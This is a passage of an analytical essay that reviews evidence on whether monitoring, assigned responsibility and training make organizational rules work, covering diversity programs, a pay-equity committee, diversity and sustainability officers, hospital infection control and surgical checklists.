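If managers evade rules that nobody checks, the same rules should work better with a monitor. Dobbin and colleagues tested whether the five rules had different effects when the employer had a federal contract, which exposes it to possible review by the Department of Labor, or a full-time diversity manager. They estimated the change in each rule's effect on eight groups under each kind of monitoring, which gave 80 estimates. Twenty-seven were significant and favored diversity, and three were significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant results.

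The table gives the effects for white women and black women. The figures for monitored workplaces are sums of the published coefficients, and asterisks mark effects that differed significantly from those in unmonitored workplaces.

| Rule | Group | No monitoring | Federal contract | Diversity manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tests | White women | −0.134 | 0.080** | 0.002 |
| Job tests | Black women | −0.152 | 0.001** | −0.228 |
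| Performance evaluations | White women | −0.089 | −0.022* | −0.141 |
| Performance evaluations | Black women | 0.013 | −0.052** | 0.251** |
| Grievance procedure | White women | −0.041 | 0.000 | −0.123 |
| Grievance procedure | Black women | −0.054 | −0.063 | 0.083** |
| Job postings | White women | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.206** |
| Job postings | Black women | −0.030 | 0.074** | −0.039 |
| Job ladders | White women | 0.115 | −0.005** | 0.044 |
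| Job ladders | Black women | −0.022 | −0.008 | 0.155** |

Federal contracts made the most difference to the effects of job tests. In unmonitored workplaces, every disadvantaged group's share of management fell by 10 to 17 percent after employers introduced tests, but among contractors these losses disappeared. Diversity managers did not clearly reduce the losses, and black men fared significantly worse after tests where the employer had a diversity manager. That estimate may be unreliable, because only 9 percent of establishment-years had job tests and 7 percent had a diversity manager, which means few had both. Ladders, by contrast, worked significantly better for four of the seven disadvantaged groups where the employer had a diversity manager.

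The evidence on grievance procedures is weaker than Dobbin and colleagues suggest. They write that federal monitoring eliminated the harm for everyone except black men and black women. But none of the eight estimates of how a federal contract changed the effect of grievance procedures is statistically significant. A significant effect among unmonitored employers and a nonsignificant one among contractors is not, by itself, good evidence that the effects differ.

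Diversity committees, which had the largest effects on women in the 2006 study, made no difference to how well the rules worked, and neither did affirmative action plans, compliance reviews or lawsuits. Dobbin and colleagues infer that managers apply rules more carefully because they expect a review, whether or not one takes place. As in 2006, however, reviews and lawsuits were themselves followed by gains, while a contract alone was followed by losses, this time for Hispanic men and Asian men as well as black women. A credible prospect of inspection may be enough to make an employer's rules work, but that doesn't make inspections unnecessary.

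Recruitment programs worked about equally well with and without monitoring, which counts against the idea that every program needs an owner. A recruiting trip may need less supervision because it is a definite task and it is obvious whether a manager went.

Diversity managers and procedures may each depend on the other to be effective, so appointing a manager alone may not be enough. In the study's model with monitoring, the coefficient for a diversity manager applies to a workplace with none of the five rules, and it is negative for five of the seven disadvantaged groups (−0.163 for black women, for example). That estimate is mostly extrapolation, because over 90 percent of workplaces had performance evaluations by 2002 and hardly any had none of the rules. In a workplace with evaluations, postings and a grievance procedure, the diversity manager's total effect on black women is 0.203, or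 odds about 22 percent higher (calculated from the published coefficients).

A change of leadership could explain the results for diversity managers, as it could for the 2006 results. This is less of a concern for the results on federal contracts, because companies seek those contracts for commercial reasons. The two kinds of monitoring had separate effects and did not reinforce each other.

Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces* draws on interviews with managers at 89 firms, which give some idea of what a monitor adds. An interviewee at one electronics company said that headquarters executives spent 10 to 15 percent of their time on diversity, while managers in the units that designed and built products spent less than 3 percent. A diversity manager at another electronics firm said she kept asking managers why they had chosen one applicant over another. Diversity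 managers have an interest in describing their work as useful, but a line manager at a food company said that if he had the chance to hire six women as delivery drivers and chose none, having to explain why "keeps you fairly honest."

### Two kinds of harassment training

The survey also asked about sexual harassment programs. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) analyzed 805 of the employers over the same years. They had no measure of harassment itself. Women often quit after being harassed, so Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that a program that reduced harassment should raise women's share of management.

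By 2002, 98 percent of these employers had a grievance procedure for harassment. After employers introduced one, Asian-American women's share of management jobs fell on average, while the shares of white, black and Hispanic women did not detectably change. In workplaces where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell, but where women held more than 37.5 percent, the losses for black and Asian-American women disappeared and Hispanic women gained. Dobbin and Kalev suggest that women managers are more likely to believe a complaint, which would mean that a procedure's effect depends heavily on who runs it.

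After employers gave their managers harassment training, the shares of management jobs held by white, black and Asian-American women rose. White women's gains were largest, at an estimated 16 percent, where there were few women managers. Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women gained 14 to 16 percent where women held the most management jobs. But after employers gave harassment training to all employees, white women's share fell and no other group of women gained.

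Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to what the courses teach. Courses for managers usually explain how to recognize harassment, intervene and use the complaints process, so they treat managers as allies of the victims. Employees usually get a list of forbidden acts and punishments, which treats the men among them as suspects. Some experiments support this explanation. Men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after training on forbidden behavior. Four months after a bystander course, which resembles manager training, Army trainees were more likely to report that they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking.

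However, the survey did not record what the courses covered, and Kalev and Dobbin (2024) acknowledge in *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias* that they cannot distinguish legalistic harassment training from training in listening and observing. The two courses also have different audiences. Managers can separate two employees or report one of them, and they are taught that they should. Training them is close to assigning responsibility to people who already have some authority, whereas most employees have little. The difference in audience could explain the results just as well as a difference in content.

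Manager training did not improve the results of grievance procedures. Its effect also did not come merely from signaling that the employer favored equality, because diversity training for managers should then have had the same effect but did not.

### Mandatory and voluntary training

The claim that mandatory diversity training does worse than voluntary training comes mainly from Dobbin and Kalev's 2016 article in Harvard Business Review. They report that five years after employers began requiring diversity training for managers, black women's share of management had fallen by 9 percent on average and Asian-Americans' by 4 to 5 percent, while white women, black men and Hispanics had made no gains. After voluntary training, the shares of black men, Hispanic men and Asian-American men and women rose by 9 to 13 percent, and white and black women's shares did not fall.

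The reliability of these figures is difficult to judge. Dobbin and Kalev say that they analyzed 829 firms and isolated the effect of each program, but their article doesn't describe the model or include a table of coefficients or standard errors. Only a minority of employers with training made it voluntary, so the estimate for voluntary training probably rests on fewer than 100 workplaces, going by the percentages in the 2006 study. Employers that let managers choose whether to attend may also differ from those that require attendance, for instance in how much they trust their managers or whether they have recently faced a lawsuit.

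An experiment at the University of Toronto supports part of the argument. White participants read a brochure criticizing prejudice against black people. Those who felt pressured to agree with it became more biased, while those who felt free to choose became less biased. But this was a laboratory test of how people respond to a message, and an employee can attend a compulsory course without feeling pressured to agree with the trainer.

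Dobbin and Kalev later put the claim more cautiously. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* (2018) says that forcing people to attend would do more harm than good "if we are right," and names legal content as a second reason why trainees might feel coerced. By 2024, Kalev and Dobbin had made content the main distinction, reporting results from over 800 firms with data up to 2015. After training that focused on complying with the law, the share of managers fell by 12 percent for white women, 14 percent for black women, and 5 to 7 percent for black men and Asian-Americans. After training that focused on working with people from different backgrounds, the share rose by 10 percent for black men, 14 percent for Hispanic men, and 8 percent for Asian-American men.

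The effect of a course's content is hard to separate from the effect of requiring attendance. Legal training is usually mandatory and often ends with an exam, while employers tend to invite managers to inclusion training. Almost all employers that offered inclusion training also ran harassment training, which makes it harder still to credit the gains to one course. There is little evidence about what would happen if an employer made its legal training voluntary or its inclusion training compulsory. The research supports changing the content more strongly than changing the attendance rule, but the evidence for both comes from comparing employers that chose their own courses.

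### What people learn and what they do

Training could fail because people don't learn the material, because they learn it but don't behave differently, or because they behave differently but don't affect the result the organization cares about. Studies of training often measure only whether people learned the material.

People learn from diversity training, but they can score well on a test of knowledge and still pass over the same candidates as before. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (Roberson, King and Hebl, 2020) describes a review that found larger effects on knowledge and skills than on attitudes. It also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of about 258 studies, in which changes in attitudes and behavior tended to fade after the training ended. In another meta-analysis, of about 39 studies, people learned more from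 courses with a live instructor and active exercises, and courses of more than four hours had stronger effects.

Measures of bias are also easy to misread. Dobbin and Kalev describe a side-by-side test of 17 short interventions, eight of which reduced white participants' unconscious bias. In a follow-up, the researchers tested eight interventions and a sham one, and all nine appeared to work, possibly because participants were learning how to do well on the test. The effects faded within days. A 12-week course by the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues did better, though few employers would pay for a course that long. Compared with a control group, it reduced measured bias, mostly among people who were already concerned about discrimination and did the exercises.

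Field experiments are more informative about behavior. Kalev and Dobbin summarize a large one by Edward Chang and colleagues, in which antibias training reduced measured bias in some groups but did not necessarily reduce discrimination. They also cite a meta-analysis of 492 studies with nearly 90,000 participants, in which training had small, short-term effects on implicit bias and none on discrimination. Unlike the workplace surveys, these results do not depend on which employers chose to adopt training, and they are consistent with the surveys. However, only the surveys support the stronger claim that training makes organizations less diverse.

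Occupational safety is a useful comparison because employees have a personal stake in the training and employers can count injuries. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey of 80 safety training programs, of which 25 changed behavior and 17 reduced injuries. They present this as a poor record, and most of the programs did fail on both measures. But injuries are rare, so a small study can easily miss a real reduction, and 17 successes are enough to reject the idea that training never affects results. The effective programs tended to have live instruction over several sessions, small groups, and practice of new routines. Kalev and Dobbin say that antibias courses rarely have these features.

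The hypothetical warehouse company could therefore expect its half-day course to teach managers how two people should lift a heavy parcel. A longer course, with practice on the packing line, would have a better chance of changing how they lift. Neither course would change the managers' bonus for parcels shipped. Kalev and Dobbin write that workplace training rarely changes people unless the employer also changes systems and routines. Someone has to be responsible for changing those systems and routines.

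## A pay committee, chief diversity officers and chief sustainability officers

The surveys of American workplaces recorded whether an employer had created a post, but not what the person in it could do. Emilio Castilla, a professor of management at MIT, studied one company that gave a committee the data to find unfair pay decisions and the authority to change them. Other researchers have compared many organizations with and without a chief diversity officer or a chief sustainability officer, and their results are much less encouraging.

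### How the committee worked

The company, a large North American service business that Castilla calls ServiCo, already had a system meant to reward merit. Supervisors rated each employee once a year, and the head of the work unit then decided the raise. The human resources department approved the decision, but WAPPP (2016), a blog report on a seminar Castilla gave at Harvard, describes this step as a rubber stamp.

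Castilla analyzed the records of about 8,900 support staff and found that some groups received smaller raises than others with the same ratings, job, unit and supervisor. Annual salary growth was 0.4 percent lower for women than for men, 0.5 percent lower for African American and Hispanic employees than for white employees, and 0.6 percent lower for foreign-born employees than for those born in the United States (*Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace*, MIT Sloan Management Review).

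A stated commitment to merit may have made this worse. Castilla and the sociologist Stephen Benard asked more than 400 people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses for fictional employees. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the company based raises entirely on performance. In one set of experiments, these participants gave men bonuses about 12 percent higher than they gave women with equal ratings. Participants who read that raises were at the manager's discretion did not favor men. Castilla suggests that managers who believe their company is fair watch their own decisions less closely.

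In the summer of 2004, Castilla presented his findings on ServiCo to nine people, including the chief executive, and recommended changes. By November, the company had a performance-reward committee with members from different divisions, including at least one executive, one human resources professional, and a new full-time employee who compiled and analyzed the pay data. Unit heads had to briefly justify each award on a form, and the committee could change awards. WAPPP reports that Castilla called the committee a task force in the truest sense, because it had a defined task and "the force to intervene."

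The company also gave managers more information about pay. Every year, the committee sent unit heads a report that let them compare their awards with those in the rest of their division. Top management received figures on pay by gender, race and foreign nationality, according to Government Executive's *The False Promise of Meritocracy* (2015). Employees did not see how unit heads had distributed the bonuses.

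### The pay gap before and after

The original gaps were small, but probably larger than Castilla's illustration implies. He imagines a man whose pay rises by 10 percent a year and a woman whose pay rises by 9.96 percent. If both start at $10 an hour, she earns 10 cents an hour less after ten years. This treats the 0.4 percent gap as a fraction of the raise. But his regressions predict each year's salary from the previous year's, so the coefficient of −0.004 for women means that their whole salary was about 0.4 percent lower. For someone earning $40,000 who is due a 10 percent raise, that works out to a loss of about $160 in the first year, compared with $16 if the gap applied only to the raise.

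Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) compares pay decisions before and after the change, using data for 1996–2003 and 2005–2009, and reports that the gap shrank. The changes in the differences between groups were jointly significant at the 0.1 percent level. In the magazine article, Castilla goes further and calls the remaining gaps negligible. In one model of the whole company, they were 0.2 percent for women, black employees and Hispanic employees, and 0.3 percent for the foreign-born. None of these was statistically distinguishable from zero, but they were about half the size of the original gaps.

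The improvement could have come from changes in staff, so Castilla repeated the comparison for 3,193 employees who worked at ServiCo throughout the period. He also repeated it for employees whose managers had been there throughout, as 88 percent of managers had. The table shows the percentage by which each group's salary was below that of comparable white men born in the United States. Two asterisks mark significance at the 1 percent level.

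| Group | Same employees, before | Same employees, after | Same managers, before | Same managers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4** | 0.2 | 0.4** | 0.3 |
| Black employees | 0.5** | 0.3 | 0.4** | 0.6 |
| Hispanic employees | 0.5** | 0.2 | 0.6** | 0.5 |
| Foreign-born employees | 0.5** | 0.4 | 0.4** | 0.6 |

Among employees who stayed, every gap narrowed. In the results for managers who stayed, two gaps grew and the other two barely shrank. Castilla considers the two sets of results similar because none of the later gaps for these managers is significant. However, those gaps lost their significance because the estimates became much less precise, with standard errors 4 to 34 times as large as before. The check therefore provides little evidence that the same managers began to treat people more equally, which was the aim of the new procedures.

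In another, more reassuring check, the distribution of ratings didn't change significantly for any group. A change could have meant that unit heads who could no longer underpay someone with a good rating were pressing supervisors to lower the rating.

The new procedures applied to all the unit heads, so the study had no comparison group and was not a randomized experiment, although an earlier version of *Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2011) called it a field experiment. The unit heads might have changed their behavior for other reasons, such as learning that a researcher had found bias in their decisions. Castilla was also evaluating measures he had recommended. There is fairly good evidence that the gap narrowed, but weaker evidence that the committee caused this.

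### Accountability and transparency together

Castilla uses "accountability" to mean procedures that make particular people responsible for fair pay, which is close to assigned responsibility. He uses "transparency" to mean making pay data available to particular people. He attributes the improvement to accountability in his 2011 abstract and to both in the 2015 paper. ServiCo introduced them together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. The reports also came from the committee, and a unit head who received one learned how the unit compared with others and that someone was checking.

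Some of Castilla's evidence favors transparency. He found no disparities in promotions or terminations before 2004, and points out that colleagues can see who gets promoted but not who gets a bigger raise. If visibility is enough to keep managers fair, the reports might have worked without a committee that could overrule anyone. However, the company made only 262 promotions in the earlier period, so he could have detected only large disparities, and promotions may have been less fair than they looked. Foreign-born employees were promoted at about half the rate of comparable employees (calculated from the published coefficient), a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

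A company could separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the committee's power over pay by sending the reports to every division and giving the committee that power in only half of them, chosen at random. It could not easily test the power without the reports, because a committee without pay data would not know which decisions to change.

### Chief diversity officers at universities

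A chief diversity officer is a senior administrator responsible for diversity across a university. In *The impact of chief diversity officers on diverse faculty hiring*, Bradley, Garven and colleagues (2022) tested whether faculty hiring at selected four-year American universities became more diverse after the universities first hired an executive-level diversity officer. They collected the dates of these first hires and combined them with public data on the makeup of the universities from 2001 to 2019.

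They found no clear effect. The estimated immediate effect was close to zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a large effect. The estimates for the first four years were small and not statistically significant. Faculties in general were becoming more diverse over this period, so a university that appointed an officer would often have seen progress afterwards and could easily have credited the officer.

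The narrow interval is less informative than it seems, because an officer could hardly have had an immediate effect. A search for a professor can take most of a year, and a department may hire only one or two people in that time. A new officer might begin by changing how search committees advertise, or by encouraging more minority students to take doctorates, and the second could take a decade to affect hiring. Four years is long enough to detect an officer's effect on searches already under way, but too short to detect the effects of slower methods.

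In Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, four higher education scholars criticized an earlier working paper version of the study. They objected mainly that it treated all officers alike. Some officers have little or no staff and a small budget, while others run several divisions with their own staff and programs. Many are not responsible for faculty hiring. Departments usually choose whom to hire, and administrators do little more than check that the departments followed procedure.

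These objections help explain the result more than they undermine it. If the typical officer can't influence a department's choice, creating the typical post is unlikely to change whom the department hires. The study cannot show what would happen if the officer could reopen a search.

In 2006, Kalev and colleagues also counted strong and weak posts together, but they found gains after employers appointed full-time diversity staff. The results may differ because company executives can tell a department manager to reconsider a promotion, whereas professors generally expect to choose their own colleagues. Kalev and colleagues also used a different measure, the makeup of management, and included promotions from within.

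The scholars' other objections are weaker. They say Bradley and colleagues should have controlled for factors such as the racial climate on campus and changes in the local population. These would bias a comparison over time only if they tended to change when universities appointed an officer. A university might well appoint one in response to a racial incident that also deterred applicants, and the study would then understate the officer's effect. The local population is less likely to change around the time of an appointment.

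### When organizations abolish the post

Researchers can also test whether diversity officers matter by studying organizations that close these posts. If the officers matter, outcomes at organizations that dismiss them should worsen relative to those at similar organizations that keep them. But if Bradley and colleagues are right about the average university post, abolishing it should make no measurable difference to faculty hiring within four years.

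A University of Michigan report on 40 chief diversity officers (Bowman Center, 2026) describes a concerted campaign to discredit diversity work in universities and elsewhere. According to Higher Education Today's *Navigating Anti-DEI in Higher Education* (2025), some officers changed nothing and waited to see how the politics developed, while others acted before an expected attack so that they could keep supporting students and staff. These interviews cover how officers responded to political pressure, but they do not measure whom the universities hired or promoted, so they cannot show what the posts achieved or what would be lost without them.

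Outcomes would be hard to study for several reasons. An organization that abolishes the post may end its training and recruitment programs at the same time, and the pressure to abolish the post may also affect who applies for jobs there. A recruitment program that the officer started may continue without her, so stable figures would not prove that she had achieved nothing. Universities that closed the post in 2025 have had little more than one annual round of faculty hiring since. Companies may also stop publishing their workforce figures once they no longer employ the person who compiled them.

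### Chief sustainability officers

Chief sustainability officers are executives responsible for a company's environmental record and often its social record. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*, 25 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had one in 2004, and 90 did in 2014.

Many measures of corporate sustainability are ratings, which can reward a company for having policies and officers whether or not it pollutes less. In *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?*, Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi (2019) used emissions instead. They studied all the S&P 500 companies that had to report toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency each year from 2006 to 2011. Companies with a sustainability officer polluted more, although the researchers had expected them to pollute less.

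Heavy polluters may be more likely to appoint an officer. To allow for this, Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi used propensity score matching, which compares companies that have an officer with companies without one that seemed about as likely to have one, based on recorded characteristics. The method cannot account for anything the researchers did not record. A company that plans to expand its chemical production might appoint an officer because it expects criticism, and its emissions would then rise whatever the officer did. The result is therefore poor evidence that officers cause pollution, but it also does not support the idea that appointing one is enough to reduce it.

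The officer's influence was positive where the company faced strict environmental regulation. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi argue that enforcement increases monitoring and accountability. The threat of a fine could also give plant managers more reason to listen to the officer. Or strictly regulated companies may appoint officers to do the work, while companies under less pressure appoint them for show. Dobbin and colleagues also found better results under outside oversight, with job tests doing less harm to diversity at federal contractors.

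Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, found a more favorable result. According to a summary by IMD, another business school, companies with a sustainability officer engaged in more socially responsible activities and fewer irresponsible ones. They also had a higher Tobin's Q, a measure of how highly the stock market values a company over the long term. *Chief sustainability officers may help companies operate more responsibly*, a one-sentence research brief from Boston College, reports the same finding on responsible and irresponsible activities.

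Both this result and the emissions result could be correct, since a company might treat its suppliers' workers better while its factories release more toxic waste. But "irresponsible activities" is a broad category, and someone has to decide what belongs in it and how serious each case is. Measuring how much of a chemical a factory releases requires less judgment, although the companies report the amounts themselves. Highly valued companies may also find it easier to afford both a sustainability officer and better conduct.

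### Data, authority and time in post

Organizations in all three groups had data on the outcome, or at least had to report it. Universities publish the makeup of their faculties, and the polluting companies reported their releases to the government each year. So data alone probably does not explain why ServiCo's committee did better. But ServiCo's data was unusually useful because the committee could compare people with the same job and rating to find particular decisions that looked unfair, whereas a university's annual total does not show which search went wrong.

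The committee could also correct what it found. Pay is easy to correct, because changing an award immediately changes the outcome. A diversity officer who objects to a department's choice usually has to persuade the department, and a sustainability officer may need someone else to approve new equipment. IMD notes that sustainability officers' duties vary widely between companies. Black, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers*, treat being among the five best-paid executives as a sign of the officer's influence. That is more informative than a job title, but a well-paid officer may still be unable to stop a project.

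How long an officer needs to make a difference probably depends on this authority. When Castilla compared 2003 with 2005 alone, the four gaps fell from between 0.4 and 0.6 percent to about 0.2 percent, although he had only 327 employees for the later year. If that estimate is right, the committee made a difference within about a year. An officer who has to work through persuasion, recruitment and new equipment would need longer, and an employer that judged both after a year would probably abolish the slower one too early.

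## Hospitals: infection-control staff and mandated checklists

A hospital's infection-control nurse can count infections, trace their sources, and tell the surgeon about them, but she cannot overrule the surgeon the way ServiCo's pay committee could overrule a unit head. Hospitals are a good place to test whether such a post helps, because the outcome is physical harm, which researchers can count patient by patient.

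A few American hospitals began to appoint infection-control staff in the 1950s and 1960s. Dixon's *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011* reports that hospitals often gave the new jobs to nurses and laboratory workers they already employed. A physician usually supervised them, often part-time and in many cases without pay, and few of the new staff had much training in epidemiology. To find out whether infection-control staff prevented nosocomial (hospital-acquired) infections, the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) started the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) in the early 1970s.

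### How SENIC counted infections

The researchers first sent hospitals a questionnaire about surveillance (looking for infections and counting them) and control (trying to prevent them). They scored each hospital on both, sorted the hospitals into 16 groups by their scores, and drew 338 at random from the groups, so the sample included many different combinations of surveillance and control.

Reviewers then checked the medical records of about 339,000 randomly chosen patients for infections of the urinary tract, surgical wounds, lungs and blood. Some of the patients had been admitted in 1970 and others in 1975 or 1976, so the researchers could compare how infection rates had changed in hospitals with strong programs and those with weak ones.

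Relying on medical records in a study like this can hide some of the benefit of employing a nurse to look for infections. She may get doctors to record symptoms more fully, so that reviewers find more infections in her hospital even if fewer patients are ill. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy of retrospective chart review* describes how the SENIC team examined this problem in one hospital by following patients directly as well as using their records.

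### What the effective programs had in common

Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) reported in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* that programs reduced infections by 32 percent when they had all four components of an effective program: organized surveillance and control, a physician trained in infection control, one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, and a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons. In hospitals without effective programs, the infection rate rose by 18 percent between 1970 and 1976.

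Few hospitals had such a program. According to the CDC's 1992 summary *Public Health Focus*, only 0.2 percent had programs that worked against all four types of infection. As a result, hospitals were preventing about 6 percent of infections nationally. If every hospital had adopted the most effective program, they would have prevented another 26 percent, or roughly half a million infections a year.

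SENIC used a random sample of hospitals but did not randomly assign infection-control nurses to them. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between hospitals and between their patients, but a change of leadership could still have produced both the new post and the better results, as in the 2006 study of diversity programs.

The physician also had to be "trained, effectual," which is a stricter requirement than holding the post. In *The "hospital epidemiologist" in U.S. hospitals, 1976-1977*, Haley (1980) found that the heads of these programs varied widely. SENIC is therefore stronger evidence for appointing a capable person with enough time for the work than for creating the title.

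Staff on this scale would have paid for themselves fairly easily. The CDC puts the cost of a program at $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for the whole country, and the cost of hospital-acquired infections at about $4 billion. A program would therefore break even if it prevented about 6 percent of infections.

The staffing ratio is harder to apply today because it describes hospitals of half a century ago. Patients now go home sooner, and Nichols (1990), in *Surveillance of the Surgical Wound*, cites studies in which about half of wound infections appeared after discharge, so the number of beds is a poor guide to the workload. Newer publications still recommend adequate staffing but offer little new measurement of its effect. Gaynes, Richards and colleagues (2001), in *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections*, list enough trained infection-control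 professionals among the critical elements of CDC's surveillance network. This is the judgment of people who ran the network, not an estimate of how many infections an extra nurse would prevent. Allerberger and Küenburg (2019), in *Organization of control of nosocomial infections in Central Eastern European countries*, still cite SENIC's 1985 results.

### Staff, measurement and feedback

SENIC cannot fully separate the effect of the staff from the effect of measurement, because the staff did the measuring. But reporting infection rates to surgeons was part of an effective program only for surgical wound infections. Programs could prevent the other three types of infection without it, which suggests that having people who looked for infections and acted on them helped in itself.

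In 1976, the body that accredits American hospitals began to require an infection surveillance and control program. Dixon credits SENIC with prompting this rule, but SENIC's main results appeared nine years later. *Update from the SENIC project* (Haley, Morgan and colleagues, 1985) compared programs in 1976 with those in a random sample of hospitals in 1983. The share of hospitals with one infection-control nurse per 250 beds had risen from 22 to 57 percent, but only 15 percent had a trained physician. In 1976, 19 percent of hospitals told surgeons their own infection rates, and by 1983 only 13 percent did.

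Hospitals had thus filled the more visible post and neglected the part of the program most likely to antagonize surgeons. This looks like partial decoupling, although the new nurses were not purely symbolic. The update estimates that hospitals were preventing 9 percent of infections by 1983, up from 6 percent. Programs of the kind that worked against urinary, blood and lung infections had become more common, but those that worked against surgical wound infections had not. These estimates come from a survey of what the programs contained, not a new review of patients' records. They are valid only if the components still worked as they had in the 1970s, so they do not retest SENIC's findings.

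Some hospitals went much further with feedback. At one that Nichols describes, a single nurse inspected 62,939 surgical wounds over ten years. Each surgeon received a yearly report comparing their infection rate with their colleagues' rates, and the surgeons discussed the hospital's figures at monthly meetings. Infections fell by almost half within six months. Most surgeons had probably not received a yearly report by then, so the monthly discussions, or knowing that someone was inspecting every wound, may have mattered more.

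The nurse found 2,960 infections, or about 25 a month, enough for a hospital to tell fairly soon whether a change is working. A company trying to prevent an AI catastrophe could not do this. The hospital's baseline is doubtful, though, because careful counting began only when the program did. Infections also fell in another ten-year program that reported rates by type of operation rather than by surgeon, so singling out individuals may not be necessary.

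Haley (1995), in *The Scientific Basis for Using Surveillance and Risk Factor Data*, estimated that giving surgeons their wound infection rates lowers those rates by 30 to 40 percent. But *CDC balks at endorsing surgeon-specific SSI rates* reports that CDC found too little evidence to recommend the practice in its guidelines on surgical infections. The guidelines' lead author also worried that it would be unfair to surgeons who operate on higher-risk patients. Even supporters admitted that they did not fully understand how feedback lowers infection rates.

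Later data can be used to compare measurement alone with measurement that leads to action. In the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, American hospitals record surgical complications using standard definitions. *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment in the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* combines studies of hospitals before and after they joined. The table shows the risk of infection after joining divided by the risk before, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 0.81 means the risk fell by 19 percent.

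| Surgical infection | Joined, no specific measures | Joined and took specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial | 0.81 (0.72–0.91) | 0.55 (0.39–0.77) |
| Deep | 0.82 (0.64–1.05) | 0.61 (0.50–0.73) |
| Organ or abdominal space | 1.15 (0.96–1.37) | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |

Superficial infections fell modestly after hospitals began measuring alone, with no clear change in the most internal ones. In hospitals that also took specific measures, all three types fell by around 40 percent. The gap between the columns probably overstates the value of acting, because hospitals tend to start such projects after an unusually bad year, when rates would have fallen anyway, and those that succeed are more likely to publish. Still, the pattern is consistent with Nichols's view that the improvements in his examples came from what hospitals did with the data. Someone has to read the figures and decide what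 to change, and a hospital can assign that job.

### A guideline on washing hands

Hospitals have also relied mostly on written rules. *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries* (Hussein, Mavalankar and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 40 American hospitals after the CDC issued a hand hygiene guideline. Every hospital changed its policies, procedures and products, and 90 percent of staff knew about the guideline, but staff did not clean their hands any more often. Hussein and colleagues report that weak administrative support and a lack of feedback may explain this.

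The same review includes two programs that did change behavior. Intensive care units in an Argentine hospital held monthly feedback meetings, posted infection rates on the wards and offered classes. Handwashing rose from 23 to 65 percent of the occasions that called for it, and infections fell from 5 to 3 per 100 patient days. A Swiss hospital put alcohol rub within easy reach and involved its senior managers and clinicians. Compliance rose from 48 to 66 percent, and infections fell from 17 to 10 percent. None of the three studies had a control group. Even so, the American result is hard to dismiss, because the hospitals adopted the rule in full and bedside practice did not change.

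### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity, check whether they have given antibiotics in time, and introduce themselves by name and role.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Complications fell at every hospital, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

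Each hospital had a local investigator who led the project, and the researchers required hospital administrators to support it. A full-time data collector with no clinical duties tracked deaths and complications. Before introducing the checklist, the local investigator learned where the hospital's care was deficient. The researchers also visited every site. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the checklist, local leadership, management support and outcome tracking.

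The checklist's own steps may not explain the whole improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. But at one hospital in a high-income country, that share stayed at 94 percent, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The new team briefings could have been responsible, but the researchers could not measure how often they took place.

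Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not account for the fall in complications. This does not fully rule out the effect, because surgical teams without an observer could still know that someone was counting their complications.

### The checklist across Ontario

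From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
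|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Ontario's rates started lower partly because about 60 percent of its operations did not involve a hospital stay, compared with about 10 percent in the eight hospitals. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, which was also not a significant change.

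### Why the results differed

Urbach and colleagues point out that low statistical power is an unlikely explanation, because they studied over 200,000 procedures. They estimated that the odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This result is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, but it is compatible with a fall of up to 20 percent. The checklist may therefore have prevented some deaths even though the reduction was not statistically significant. If the drop from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 60 deaths in three months (calculated from the published rates). The data leave less room for a reduction in complications, because the confidence interval excludes a fall of much more than 10 percent, although hospital administrative data may miss some complications.

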